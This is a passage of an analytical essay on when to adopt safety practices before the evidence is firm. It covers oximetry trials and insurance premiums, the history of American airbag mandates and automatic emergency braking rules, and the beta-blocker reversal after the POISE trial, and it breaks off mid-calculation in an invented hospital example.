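The trial was large enough to detect a moderate fall in common complications. Cooper reports that if oximetry had cut all complications by a quarter, the trial would have had only a 0.2% chance of missing the effect, so a benefit of that size is very unlikely. But the oximeter's main purpose was to prevent rare disasters, and the trial had far too few patients to show whether it did.

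At Harvard's rate of 11 serious accidents per million patients, the number to expect among the roughly 10,400 Danish patients without oximeters was:

10,400 × 11 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.11

This group had about a 90% chance of having no such accident, in which case the oximeter would have had nothing to prevent. The table compares this with other outcomes.

| Outcome | Rate | Expected among 10,400 patients |
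|---|---|---|
| Any complication after surgery | 9.4% | 978 |
| Heart attack | 0.15% | 16 |
| Death to which anesthesia may have contributed | 0.034% | 3 or 4 |
| Serious accident of the kind counted at Harvard | 0.0011% | 0.11 |

Harvard's figure covers healthier patients and only the accidents that reached the insurer, so the true Danish rate may have been higher. Even at five times Harvard's rate, the expected number of accidents across both groups in the trial would be only about one.

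Moller told a meeting in 1992 that a trial would need 500,000 patients to show a 25% fall in heart attacks. For deaths linked to anesthesia, Cooper's report gives about a million, although the usual formula gives about 1.7 million. If monitors prevent eight out of every 11 accidents like those at Harvard, a trial would need about 4.6 million patients to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. That is more than 200 trials the size of the Danish one. Moller suggested international trials limited to older and sicker patients, who have more complications. This would help with heart attacks, but much less with misplaced tubes, which can kill patients of any age or health.

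Researchers therefore turned to cases that had already gone wrong. *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989) examined 1,175 closed malpractice claims from 17 insurers. The anesthesiologists who reviewed them judged that better monitoring could have prevented the injury in 31.5% of the 1,097 claims with enough detail. They thought oximetry and capnography together could have helped in 93% of these preventable cases, or about 320. The preventable injuries also cost 11 times as much as the others.

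This is good evidence about how patients came to harm, but it probably overstates what the monitors could do. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, and a capnograph looks much more useful to someone who already knows the tube was in the wrong place. In a real operation, someone also has to notice the reading and act on it. Cooper reports that the reviewers agreed poorly about individual cases. A later analysis of the same claims database, which Hannenberg quotes, found that death and brain damage had become a smaller share of claims between 1975 and 2000, but that the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of the two monitors.

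The case is strongest for using carbon dioxide to check the placement of the breathing tube. Misplaced tubes are common in the claims, listening to the chest often misses them, and the carbon dioxide test detects them within a few breaths. Oximetry in routine surgery must benefit the average patient only slightly, but it could still prevent a few deaths in every million operations.

### Do lower premiums prove that it worked?

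Eichhorn regards the fall in insurance premiums as a form of "proof". Harvard's anesthesiologists paid 33% less in 1989 than in 1988, and 66% less in 1991 than in 1986. He argues that insurers would cut prices this far only if accidents had become fewer and milder.

But part of the 33% had nothing to do with anesthesia. Holzer (1989), in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, wrote on behalf of the insurer that the figure included a cut for every specialty. The size of that cut can be estimated from the specialty's risk rating, which is the number by which an insurer multiplies its lowest premium. Harvard's insurer had already lowered the rating for anesthesia from 5.0 to 4.0 by September 1987, according to APSF's *Good News and Bad News on Safety* (1987), and it stood at 3.0 in 1989. Going from 4.0 to 3.0 lowers the premium by 25%, so that is the most the rating could have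 contributed that year. The general cut must have supplied the rest, which is at least 11%:

0.75 × 0.89 ≈ 0.67

The 66% figure has the same problem. A fall in the rating from 5.0 to 3.0 accounts for a 40% cut, so the rest must have come from later changes to the rating or from cuts for all doctors, which were common at the time. The Bangor Daily News reported that Maine's main insurers cut malpractice rates by 20% in 1989 and by about 15% soon afterwards, a combined cut of about a third.

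The rating is a fairer test because it compares anesthesia with other specialties. It fell by 30% to 40% at three insurers, one of them national. This is good evidence that anesthesia claims were becoming less expensive relative to those in other specialties, and probably also that patients were suffering fewer severe injuries.

The insurers' price cuts are much weaker evidence that the standards made anesthesia safer. Insurers were already lowering the rating within a year of the national vote, before they could have seen many of its results. Some of the cuts were also a reward for promising to use monitors, which shows that insurers expected the monitors to work. And anesthesia may have been getting safer for years. Islam and Auerbach cite estimates of about 5,000 anesthesia deaths a year in the United States in the 1970s and about half that in the 1980s. The lower estimate was published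 in 1985, before the ASA had any standards. Both numbers are rough, but better training and safer drugs could have produced such a decline. Pierce himself accepted that the causes were "hotly debated".

The best support comes from Massachusetts. Turpin reports that the state-controlled insurer averaged six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen between 1975 and 1987, when it began its discounts for monitoring. From January 1988 to March 1989 it had none. At the old rate we would expect at least seven, and the chance of getting none would be less than one in 1,000. But claims often arrive long after the injury, so some of the missing claims should have come from operations before the agreement, and the discounts cannot explain their absence. Pierce also counts 27 major claims of this kind at the same insurer in the 18 months to the end of 1986, more than twice Turpin's average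 rate. Either Turpin and Pierce counted differently or those months were unusually bad, in which case some of the improvement was regression to the mean.

### Operating rooms without an oximeter

Oximeters reached poorer countries much more slowly. In 2010, some twenty years after the ASA made them compulsory, about 77,000 operating rooms worldwide had none. The charity Lifebox, founded in 2011, has since given out more than 37,000 in 116 countries, but its *Pulse Oximetry* says that 15% of operating beds still lack one.

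Most patients having surgery in low- and middle-income countries are now monitored with a pulse oximeter. *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, a report by a *Lancet Global Health* commission, found that staff used oximetry for 91% of patients in operating rooms there, but for only 19% of patients admitted to general hospitals.

The remaining gaps are mostly in smaller hospitals. *Outlining the global variation in resources for traumatic brain injury care* surveyed 153 centres that treat head injuries, and all but two always had oximeters in their operating rooms. But *Adoption, Impact, and Economic Considerations of Pulse Oximetry and Oxygen Systems*, a review of surgery in Africa, reports that district hospitals often cannot monitor patients properly, even though they do most of the emergency and obstetric surgery. Broken equipment and unreliable electricity are recurring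 problems.

Oximeters may also do more good in these hospitals than they did in Denmark. Pedersen and colleagues note that all the trials took place in rich countries with high standards of anesthesia and nursing, where staff had other ways of catching a problem. Capnographs have been slower to arrive. Akankwatsa's *Closing the safety gap in Uganda's operating rooms* describes two charities bringing them to Ugandan hospitals about four decades after the ASA first encouraged American anesthesiologists to use them.

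## Why did airbags take almost thirty years to become standard in American cars?

Insurance discounts helped anesthesiologists pay for oximeters, but carmakers had no similar financial incentive to fit airbags. They would have to absorb the cost or pass it on to their customers, while most of the savings from fewer injuries would go to those customers and their insurers. Regulators proposed a rule in 1969, but airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the 1998 model year, and in all light trucks until 1999. For most of that time, carmakers could meet the government's rules with cheaper seat belts, and the government twice withdrew new rules before they took effect. Airbags spread quickly only from about 1990, when a rule applied to every new car and buyers preferred airbags to the seat belts that also satisfied it.

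### How an airbag works

In a head-on crash the car stops in about a tenth of a second, but an unbelted driver keeps moving until something gets in the way, usually the steering wheel. The average force on the driver's body depends on the distance over which it stops:

average force = mass × speed² ÷ (2 × stopping distance)

Stopping over 30 centimetres instead of five cuts the force to a sixth. An airbag provides some of that distance and spreads the force over the head and chest. When a sensor detects a crash, an inflator fills a folded bag with gas within a few hundredths of a second. The bag lets the gas out as the driver sinks into it. Because the bag has to be in place before the driver reaches it, it bursts out fast enough to endanger anyone sitting too close.

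Seat belts also slow the body gradually, and federal rules had required them in new cars since 1968, but few people wore them. The Department of Transportation therefore became interested in passive restraints, which protect people without requiring them to do anything. The main candidate besides airbags was the automatic belt, which was attached to the door and closed around the occupant when the door shut. In 1977 the department's car safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

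### The interlock

Regulators issued about 60 notices on the subject between 1967 and 1983, according to White (1983), *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co*, the Supreme Court opinion on the dispute. After the 1969 proposal, a 1972 rule required passive restraints for everyone in the front seats of cars built after August 1975. For the two years before that, carmakers could instead fit an interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front buckled their belts. Ford had asked for this option in 1970.

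Most makers chose the interlock for their 1974 models. Drivers hated it, and many disconnected the wires. In 1974 Congress banned any safety rule that relied on it and gave itself a veto over future rules on passive restraints. The interlock would have raised belt use cheaply if people had tolerated it. After it failed, officials had good reason to worry about what else the public would refuse.

### GM's airbag cars

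General Motors (GM) offered airbags as an option on some Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs from 1974 to 1976. It had prepared to build more than 100,000 cars with airbags and had hoped to sell 300,000, but it sold little more than 10,000. The fullest account is Abeles (2004), *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, which examines how carmakers responded to the airbag rules.

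These sales are weak evidence of what well-informed buyers would have done, though opponents could cite them as proof that nobody wanted airbags. The *Wall Street Journal* found in 1976 that many GM dealers knew little about the option, rarely mentioned it and often talked customers out of it. Some people who asked for a car with airbags could not find one. GM replied that it had given dealers a ten-minute film, advertised in the 20 largest markets and charged less than the airbags cost to make. Deliberate sabotage is a poor explanation, because it seems unlikely that GM paid for tooling for 100,000 cars in order to sell a tenth of them. But once regulators had put off the deadline, GM had little reason to keep promoting a product that lost money.

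There were also too few of these cars to measure how many lives airbags would save. Ten thousand cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, would cover 100 million miles. At the 1960 death rate, which was higher than in the 1970s, about four people a year would have died over that distance. Even a device that prevented a quarter of those deaths would have saved one person a year, far too few to distinguish from chance. The evidence for airbags in the 1970s came mainly from crash tests with dummies. These tests gave good reason to think airbags would protect an average adult in a frontal crash, but they were much less useful for estimating the total benefit.

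### Repeal and the Supreme Court

In December 1976 William Coleman, the secretary of transportation, suspended the requirement. He accepted that passive restraints were affordable and worked, but he expected the public to resist them. He proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars instead. By the same arithmetic, around 200 people a year might have died in that many cars, so researchers could have detected a moderate reduction in deaths within a few years. But Coleman left office weeks later, and his successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary. In 1977 Adams ordered passive restraints for large cars from the 1982 model year and for all cars by 1984.

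The next administration took office in 1981, when the car industry was in financial trouble. It delayed the rule and then repealed it. NHTSA still thought the technology worked, but carmakers had changed their plans. In 1977 the agency had expected them to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned automatic belts for about 99%, and most of these would detach easily. A driver who detached the belt would have to fasten it by hand again, which people already weren't doing. NHTSA concluded that a rule costing about $1 billion might achieve almost nothing.

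NHTSA was probably right about detachable belts, but it could have dealt with the problem by requiring airbags. State Farm, a car insurer, sued together with an insurers' association, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for them. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered an airbag-only rule before giving up. The court observed that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost". The ruling required the government to reconsider and to give proper reasons for whatever it decided, but it did not require airbags.

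In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, by then the secretary of transportation, announced a rule requiring passive restraints in 10% of each maker's 1987 cars, 25% of its 1988 cars, 40% of its 1989 cars and all of its 1990 cars. Automatic belts still qualified. Dole doubted that airbags would be as cost-effective as belts, and feared that forcing them on people who did not know them would cause a backlash. But she let each airbag car count as one and a half, so a maker that chose airbags could meet the 10% target with under 7% of its cars.

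Dole also included a clause that would cancel the rule if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Carmakers campaigned for such laws, but too few states passed qualifying ones, so the rule stood.

### Why the makers resisted

Carmakers' main public argument was that airbags cost too much, and they said buyers would not pay for them. They also feared lawsuits. If a driver left a belt unbuckled and died, few people would blame the manufacturer, but an airbag that failed in a crash, went off for no reason or injured somebody would be the manufacturer's fault. An airbag may sit unused for ten years and then has to work within milliseconds, and drivers can't feel it deteriorating the way they can feel their brakes wearing out.

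After 1990, liability also began to give carmakers a reason to install airbags. People injured in cars without airbags sued, arguing that the makers had known airbags could save lives. Carmakers settled some of these cases before the Supreme Court ruled against such claims in 2000.

The carmakers also thought they could defeat the rule, and Abeles gives this a good deal of weight. Congress had written deadlines for exhaust emissions into law, and a company could get a one-year extension only by showing that it had tried in good faith and failed. But an agency had set the airbag deadline, and the next secretary could change it. After the first delay, the carmakers knew that lobbying and lawsuits could work. A company that spent heavily on airbags risked ending up like GM, with equipment for a rule that no longer existed.

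### What airbags were expected to cost and what they did cost

The cost forecasts varied enormously, mainly because forecasters assumed different numbers of cars. NHTSA later measured the cost by hiring engineers to take finished airbag systems apart. According to Simons (2024), *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, the engineers identify the materials, labour and tooling needed for every component, and the agency then adds a standard mark-up to estimate the price to a buyer. The table gives forecasts and measurements that Abeles collected, in 2002 dollars.

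| Estimate | Assumed production | Price per car |
|---|---|---|
| GM forecast, 1981 | 100,000 | $2,039 |
| Ford forecast, 1982 | 200,000 | $1,476 |
| GM forecast, 1982 | 400,000 | $1,036 |
| Ford forecast, 1982 | Nearly all cars | $419 |
| GM forecast, 1982 | Nearly all cars | $344 |
| NHTSA forecast, 1982 | Nearly all cars | $200 |
| Measured, Ford Tempo, 1988 study | 25,000 | $1,233 |
| Measured, Ford Tempo, 1988 study | 350,000 | $390 |
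| Measured, Ford Crown Victoria, 1992 study | 300,000 | $251 |
| Measured, Ford Taurus, 2000 study | 250,000 | $180 |

The measured prices are for a driver's airbag alone, and most of the forecasts do not specify whether they cover one airbag or two, so the comparison is rough. A pair of airbags on the 2000 Taurus cost about $330.

Abeles concludes that the government's cost forecasts were more realistic than the carmakers'. That is true of the averages, which were $1,032 for the industry and $474 for the government, insurers, suppliers and other outsiders, but the industry's average mixes forecasts for small and large production runs. When Ford and GM assumed airbags in nearly every car, their forecasts were close to what the first mass-produced systems cost, and NHTSA's was too low for those systems. The carmakers' high forecasts were roughly right for small production runs, as the Tempo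 shows, but misleading as estimates of what a rule requiring airbags would cost.

The makers could justify assuming small runs because the rules allowed automatic belts. Airbags were expensive because few cars would have them, and few cars would have them because belts were cheaper. A rule that required airbags would have guaranteed large runs from the start. Abeles fitted a curve to the limited data available, for a pair of airbags:

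price ≈ $10,051 × N^(−0.196)

N is the number of units. Each doubling cuts the price by about 13%, so going from 100,000 units to two million would cut it by 44%. Abeles offers the curve only as an illustration, and it does not separate the effect of larger production runs from that of better technology, though both mattered. For example, early systems used three or four mechanical crash sensors, while later ones typically needed one electronic sensor.

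The makers also seem to have chosen accounting that was unfavourable to airbags. An internal government memo of 1979, with the subject line "Outrageous Air Bag Costs", recorded that GM expected to spend $221 on each system and charge $581, or 2.6 times as much. At the usual mark-up of about twice the cost, the price would have been around $440.

### What changed around 1990

Insurers had pressed for airbags for years because they paid for the injuries. Besides suing, State Farm tried cars with airbags on the road, and Allstate advertised airbags as early as 1975. The federal government bought more than 5,000 Ford Tempos with airbags, which helped Ford start selling airbag-equipped cars to other buyers. For the 1987 model year, Ford offered the airbag as an $815 option and reportedly still lost money on it.

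Mercedes-Benz showed that airbags could help sell cars. It introduced them in the United States as an option on some 1984 models and ran television advertisements in which a dummy hit an airbag in slow motion. By 1989 it was reportedly making a profit on them. Chrysler, which sold to less wealthy customers, announced in 1988 that all its new cars would have a driver's airbag by 1990. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had fought airbags as president of Ford, but he now appeared in commercials with people who had survived crashes in Chryslers.

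Buyers also disliked automatic belts, which were awkward to use, and some probably chose an airbag mainly to avoid them. Surveys suggest that the share of buyers who put safety first rose from under 10% in the 1980s to about a third in the late 1990s. But different firms ran the earlier and later surveys, so part of that rise may come from how they asked.

Abeles writes that the three big Detroit companies went from a little over 400,000 airbag cars in 1989 to nearly two million in 1990. But in the same study's company figures, the number roughly tripled, from 645,000 to 1.84 million. Chrysler's total rose from 145,000 to 654,000.

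### Did the law or the buyers do more?

The yearly sales figures help to separate the two. The percentages below come from Abeles's counts, some of which are rounded.

| Model year | Passive restraints required | Automatic belts | Driver's airbag | Passenger's airbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 10% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| 1988 | 25% | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| 1989 | 40% | 40% | 6% | 0% |
| 1990 | 100% | 65% | 25% | under 1% |
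| 1991 | 100% | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| 1992 | 100% | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| 1993 | 100% | 29% | 59% | 15% |
| 1994 | 100% | 11% | 81% | 56% |
| 1995 | 100% | 0% | 93% | 83% |
| 1996 | 100% | 0% | 97% | 91% |

Up to 1990, the share of new cars with either automatic belts or airbags rose almost exactly as fast as Dole's schedule required. Few makers went far beyond the schedule, so the law clearly forced them to replace ordinary belts. But it didn't require airbags, and at first most makers chose automatic belts.

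The best evidence that buyers wanted airbags is how quickly Japanese makers adopted them. In the 1990 model year, only 6% of the cars they sold in America had airbags, compared with a third of Detroit's. Automatic belts had saved them money, and they raised prices that year by an average of $205, while Detroit raised its prices by $805. They could legally have kept using the belts, but 54% of their 1992 cars had airbags, a slightly higher share than Detroit's. President Bush did not sign the law requiring airbags until 18 December 1991, when the 1992 models were already on sale. Makers may have expected the law, but competition for buyers is the simpler explanation.

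The 1991 law required both front airbags in 95% of each maker's cars built from September 1996, and in all of them a year later. The deadlines for light trucks were one year later. Makers were ahead of the deadlines for cars, so the law probably did more for trucks and for passenger airbags, which hardly any cars had in 1991. Makers also had another reason to add passenger airbags. From the 1994 model year, they had to give the front passenger a passive restraint even if the car had a driver's airbag, which helps explain the jump that year.

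Airbags would probably have become common eventually without a mandate. Airbag production in Europe, where no such law applied, rose from 7.8 million units in 1995 to 24.8 million in 2000, though by then American sales had brought the price down. In the United States, the 1984 rule got carmakers to start, and buyers then pushed them towards the better device, the airbag. In the 1970s, with neither a firm rule nor interested buyers, carmakers had produced only GM's 10,000 airbag-equipped cars.

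### The people airbags killed

From 1990 to 2003, airbags reportedly killed 231 people in the United States, in crashes mild enough that most of them should have survived. The dead were 119 children, 23 infants, 79 drivers and 10 adult passengers. Many of the children were unbelted and had slid forward before the crash. Infants in rear-facing seats had their heads right beside the airbag, and short drivers, often women, sat close to the steering wheel. Yearly deaths peaked in 1997.

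GM, Volvo and other carmakers had warned that airbags were dangerous to children and to anyone sitting out of position. Some of the industry's other warnings had much less basis. One Ford advertisement described "an enormous pillow thrust in your face" at 60 miles an hour, and NHTSA answered that airbags had never gone off like that in millions of miles of testing. After years of exaggerated objections, regulators may have found it easy to dismiss the valid warning about children and out-of-position occupants.

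The government's own test made airbags more dangerous for small people. To pass, an airbag had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a barrier. An unbelted man flies forward quickly, so the airbag had to inflate faster and harder than a belted person needs. The test made sense when regulators wanted to protect people who would not buckle up. By the mid-1990s most Americans did wear belts, but small people were still exposed to a force designed for unbelted men of average size.

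In 1997 NHTSA allowed carmakers to use a gentler test, and they reduced the power of the airbags in their 1998 and 1999 models. The agency also let some owners install a switch to turn off the passenger airbag. Hollowell, a former research director at NHTSA, describes these measures as short-term steps towards a May 2000 rule that required "advanced" airbags. Many advanced airbags switch off when a child is in the seat, or inflate more gently.

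Deaths fell after 1997 even though the number of cars with airbags kept growing. The redesign surely helped, but parents were also changing where children sat. Volvo ran advertisements telling parents to put children in the back seat, and GM wrote to seven million owners. Because both changes happened at the same time, we can't tell from the fall in deaths alone how much the redesign achieved.

### How many lives airbags have saved

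NHTSA now estimates that frontal airbags have saved more than 50,000 lives. Nobody can count people who would have died, so the agency works backwards from those who did. Kahane (2015), *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, describes a model that combines a national record of fatal crashes with estimates of each device's effectiveness. If airbags prevent a share e of deaths, then:

lives saved = deaths in cars with airbags × e ÷ (1 − e)

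If e is 20% and 800 people die in cars with airbags, then 1,000 would have died without the airbags, so the airbags saved 200. If e were 10%, with the same 800 deaths, the airbags would have saved only 89. The estimate of lives saved therefore depends heavily on e, although Kahane reports that follow-up studies have found much the same value for airbags over time.

By August 2003 the agency estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 lives, about 55 for each person they had killed. But more than 60% of those killed were children or infants, while adults received most of the benefit.

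The benefit was also much smaller than officials had predicted. Fifty thousand lives over about thirty years is fewer than 2,000 a year, whereas NHTSA forecast in 1977 that passive restraints would save 12,000 a year. One reason is that old cars stay on the road. In 2003, five years after airbags became compulsory in new cars, only 55% of cars and light trucks had a pair. Another is that belt use reached 86% by 2012, so there were fewer people for airbags to save. Abeles judges that NHTSA overstated the benefits of airbags by more than it understated their cost. The case for hurrying was therefore weaker than it seemed to officials who thought 12,000 lives a year were at stake.

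### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent crash, became standard much faster than airbags did. In March 2016, 20 automakers that sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States promised to fit it to virtually all their cars and lighter trucks by September 2022. They made the pledge to NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group. NHTSA expected the pledge to make the technology standard three years sooner than a regulation would, and all 20 automakers had met it by the end of 2023.

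The pledge required much less of the makers than the airbag rules had. They already sold the technology, and the braking tests ran at no more than 25 miles an hour and did not involve pedestrians. When the institute later tested systems meant to detect pedestrians, many did badly in the dark. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the institute then asked NHTSA to require better systems.

Congress ordered a rule on automatic emergency braking in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, detect pedestrians by day and by night, and brake automatically at up to 90 miles an hour when a crash with another vehicle is imminent. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. The Insurance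 Institute for Highway Safety welcomed the rule but thought five years was too long.

Automakers asked NHTSA to reconsider its rule on automatic emergency braking. The agency made only small changes, such as correcting an error in one pedestrian test, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The automakers' trade association called this "a disastrous decision" and sued in January 2025, three days before a new administration took office. The court paused the case the next month while the government reviewed the rule.

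On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the 2029 deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The agency's reason, given in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is that the technology has improved less than expected and 2025 models still struggle to avoid crashes at high speed and in poor light. Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the extension "an unnecessary delay". The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA makes the change final. The test results are a better argument for waiting than the carmakers' cost forecasts were in 1981, but they also show that a pledge the carmakers could easily meet has not produced brakes that work reliably at night.

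## When is it right to wait before adopting a safety practice?

Delaying the braking rule from 2029 to 2031 will lead to more deaths if carmakers could have met the original deadline. But some safety measures do harm, as early airbags did to children. Anyone deciding whether to adopt a practice therefore risks either delaying one that works or adopting one that is useless or dangerous.

Histories of neglected discoveries mainly record cases where people rejected a practice that worked. People remember Semmelweis because he was right about handwashing, and hardly anybody writes about a doctor whose colleagues sensibly ignored a useless treatment. The famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how often doubters are wrong.

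### How often accepted practices fail a better test

A medical reversal occurs when a better study finds that an established practice does not help or does harm. In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues searched ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* for reversals. Of 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested one that doctors already used. In 146 of these (40%), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment. Another 138 (38%) confirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

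The figure of about 40% covers only practices that somebody thought worth testing again, in studies that one journal chose to print. Advisory Board (2013), a health-care research firm, misread it as a sign that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. Researchers seldom test practices that nobody doubts, such as splinting a broken leg. The share of ineffective practices across all of medicine is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much, because untested practices may include many that don't work.

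Newer counts have produced lower shares of reversals. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 1,644 trials of established practices, or 24%. The figures in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* give a share of 13% in leading cancer journals, or 64 of 495 trials. Some of these reversals may be mistaken, since a trial that is too small can miss a real benefit. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the 396, while the rest had an inconclusive review or none.

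Several of the 396 are safety practices. In one trial, ten intensive care units required staff to wear gloves and gowns for every contact with a patient, and patients there picked up resistant bacteria about as often as patients in ten units without the rule. In another, doctors gave stroke patients long compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. Clots formed in 10% of patients with the stockings and 10.5% of those without, but 5% of the stockings group had adverse events, compared with 1% of the other group.

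### Beta blockers around surgery

Beta blockers are drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Surgery triggers stress hormones that do the opposite, so the heart needs more oxygen, and a patient with narrowed arteries may have a heart attack. Giving such patients a beta blocker before surgery made good sense, and small trials in the 1990s seemed to confirm that it helped.

The most striking trial was DECREASE I, which a team led by Don Poldermans at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam published in 1999. It randomised 112 patients having major blood vessel surgery. According to *Assessment and Management of Ischaemic Heart Disease in Non-Cardiac Surgery*, 3.4% of those on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 34% of the others, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Only about 20 patients in total had either outcome. Stopping early also tends to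 exaggerate a benefit, because researchers are most likely to stop when chance has favoured the treatment.

Official approval came quickly. In 2001 AHRQ's *Making Health Care Safer* placed beta blockers in the top category among more than 70 safety practices. Other American bodies added them to a national list of safe practices and to quality-of-care measures, as *Quantity Over Quality* recounts. The anesthesiologist Royster (2002) cited a European study in which only 27% of patients having vascular surgery received beta blockers, and hoped that official backing would raise awareness. At that point beta blockers looked like a proven practice that doctors were slow to adopt.

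Some doctors wrote to the APSF's newsletter to object, and one of them, Kleinman, asked for a larger trial. In *AHRQ Responds*, Shojania, Wachter and McDonald (2002) defended the report, which they had edited. They conceded that the evidence was "not ironclad", and that beta blockers ranked so high partly because the evidence for other practices was so poor. They wrote that the decision depended on whether one would rather risk adopting a useless or harmful practice or risk missing a good one. They preferred to promote the drugs and study the results afterwards.

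A larger trial, POISE, began recruiting that October. It enrolled 8,351 patients who had diseased arteries or were at risk of them, at 190 hospitals in 23 countries. Half took the beta blocker metoprolol and half took a placebo, starting two to four hours before surgery and continuing for 30 days. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. *Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery (POISE trial)* (Devereaux, Yang and colleagues, 2008) reported the results.

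| Within 30 days | Metoprolol | Placebo | Difference per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 176 (4.2%) | 239 (5.7%) | 15 fewer |
| Stroke | 41 (1.0%) | 19 (0.5%) | 5 more |
| Death from any cause | 129 (3.1%) | 97 (2.3%) | 8 more |

Metoprolol, a beta blocker, prevented heart attacks, as its supporters had predicted, but it also caused strokes and probably deaths. Low blood pressure is a likely reason, since it affected 15% of the metoprolol group and 10% of the placebo group. The drug did better than placebo on the trial's main outcome, which combined heart attacks, cardiac arrests and cardiovascular deaths, so a trial that measured only that outcome would have supported using beta blockers. But about two-thirds of the patients with non-fatal heart attacks had no heart attack symptoms, while most of those with non-fatal strokes ended up incapacitated or needing help with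 everyday life.

The result for deaths is the least certain of the three. The 95% interval runs from a 3% increase in risk to a 74% increase, so the true harm could be very small. Even if the best estimate is right, no single doctor would have noticed the effect, because a hospital treating 200 such patients a year would have had about six deaths instead of five.

Devereaux and colleagues also pooled the earlier trials and noticed that one small trial, DECREASE I, had an extreme result that disagreed with the others. Three years later, in November 2011, Erasmus dismissed Poldermans for scientific misconduct (DutchNews.nl, *Erasmus medical centre sacks professor for ‘scientific misconduct’*, 2011). The hospital announced that he had used fictitious data in one study, according to MDedge. Poldermans accepted responsibility for missing consent forms but denied fraud. He told CardioExchange that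 water had damaged some of his records and that the hospital had thrown others away (*Erasmus Medical Center Releases Final Report on Cardiovascular Research Scandal*, 2012).

*Analyzing DECREASE trials to estimate evidence of data manipulation* (2017) estimates the chance of a result as extreme as DECREASE I's at about one in 10,000, if beta blockers had the same effect in that trial as in others. The effect may have differed, because the Dutch team used a different beta blocker and started it at least a week before surgery.

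The guidelines changed slowly. In 2009, a year after POISE, a European Society of Cardiology guideline chaired by Poldermans advised doctors to start beta blockers in patients with heart disease who were having high-risk surgery. Cole and Francis (2014), in *Perioperative β blockade*, report that the advice stayed at the strongest level until 31 July 2014, more than six years after POISE and nearly three after the Dutch trials lost their credibility. They also cite their own pooled analysis of the remaining trials, which found 27% more deaths with beta blockers, but about four-fifths of its patients came from POISE, so it adds little independent evidence.

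Critics claimed that following the European advice on beta blockers might have caused 10,000 deaths a year in Britain. *Beta-blocking agents in cardiovascular disease; are they here to stay?* points out that nobody knows how many doctors followed it, so the real number was probably much smaller. Many doctors seem to have changed their practice before the guidelines changed. The Australian and New Zealand anesthetists' college credits the POISE trial with making doctors much more selective about using beta blockers (ANZCA's *Beta blockers in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery*).

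The American Heart Association's *2024 Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Management slide set* (2024) still recommends continuing beta blockers around surgery for patients who already take them. It advises against starting them on the day of surgery unless the need is urgent, but patients with a new medical reason to take them may start more than a week before surgery.

### A rule for deciding

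Somebody who has to decide on imperfect evidence can compare what the practice is likely to gain with what it is likely to lose:

adopt now if: chance it works × benefit > chance it harms × harm + cost

Comparing benefit, harm and cost requires putting them in the same unit, which means judging how much each outcome matters. Metoprolol prevented three heart attacks for every stroke it caused. A patient who thinks a stroke is more than three times as bad as a heart attack should refuse it, even without counting the extra deaths.

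The rule leaves out the option of waiting for a better study. Waiting gives up whatever good the practice would have done in the meantime, but avoids the cost and harm of a practice that turns out to fail. Waiting is worth more when the practice is harder to undo. A hospital that can drop a practice the day the study's results come out gains very little by waiting for them.

Suppose a hospital is considering two measures against infection, a reminder card at every bedside and new ventilation for its operating rooms. All the numbers here are invented. In three years, a study of each measure will show correctly whether it works, at no cost to the hospital. The hospital can withdraw the cards at any time, but if it installs the ventilation, it must keep it for the rest of its 20-year planning period.

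| Invented example | Reminder cards | New ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it works | 30% | 60% |
| Benefit if it works | $1 million a year | $1 million a year |
| Chance it harms | 5% | 10% |
| Harm if it does | $200,000 a year | $500,000 a year |
| Cost | $50,000 a year | $8 million at the start |
| Expected value over 20 years, adopting now | $5.6 million | $3.0 million |
| Expected value over 20 years, waiting for the study | $4.8 million | $5.4 million |

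The evidence for the cards is weak, but their expected value is still positive in each year before the study reports:

30% × $1,000,000 − 5% × $200,000 − $50,000 = $240,000

Waiting three years would lose $720,000 of expected benefit and gain nothing, because the hospital can withdraw the cards if the study's results are unfavorable.

The ventilation is twice as likely to work, and it also passes the simple rule:

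60% × $20 million − 10% × $10 million − $8 million = $3 million

But if the hospital waits, it will spend the $8 million only if the ventilation works, and will then have 17 years of benefit:

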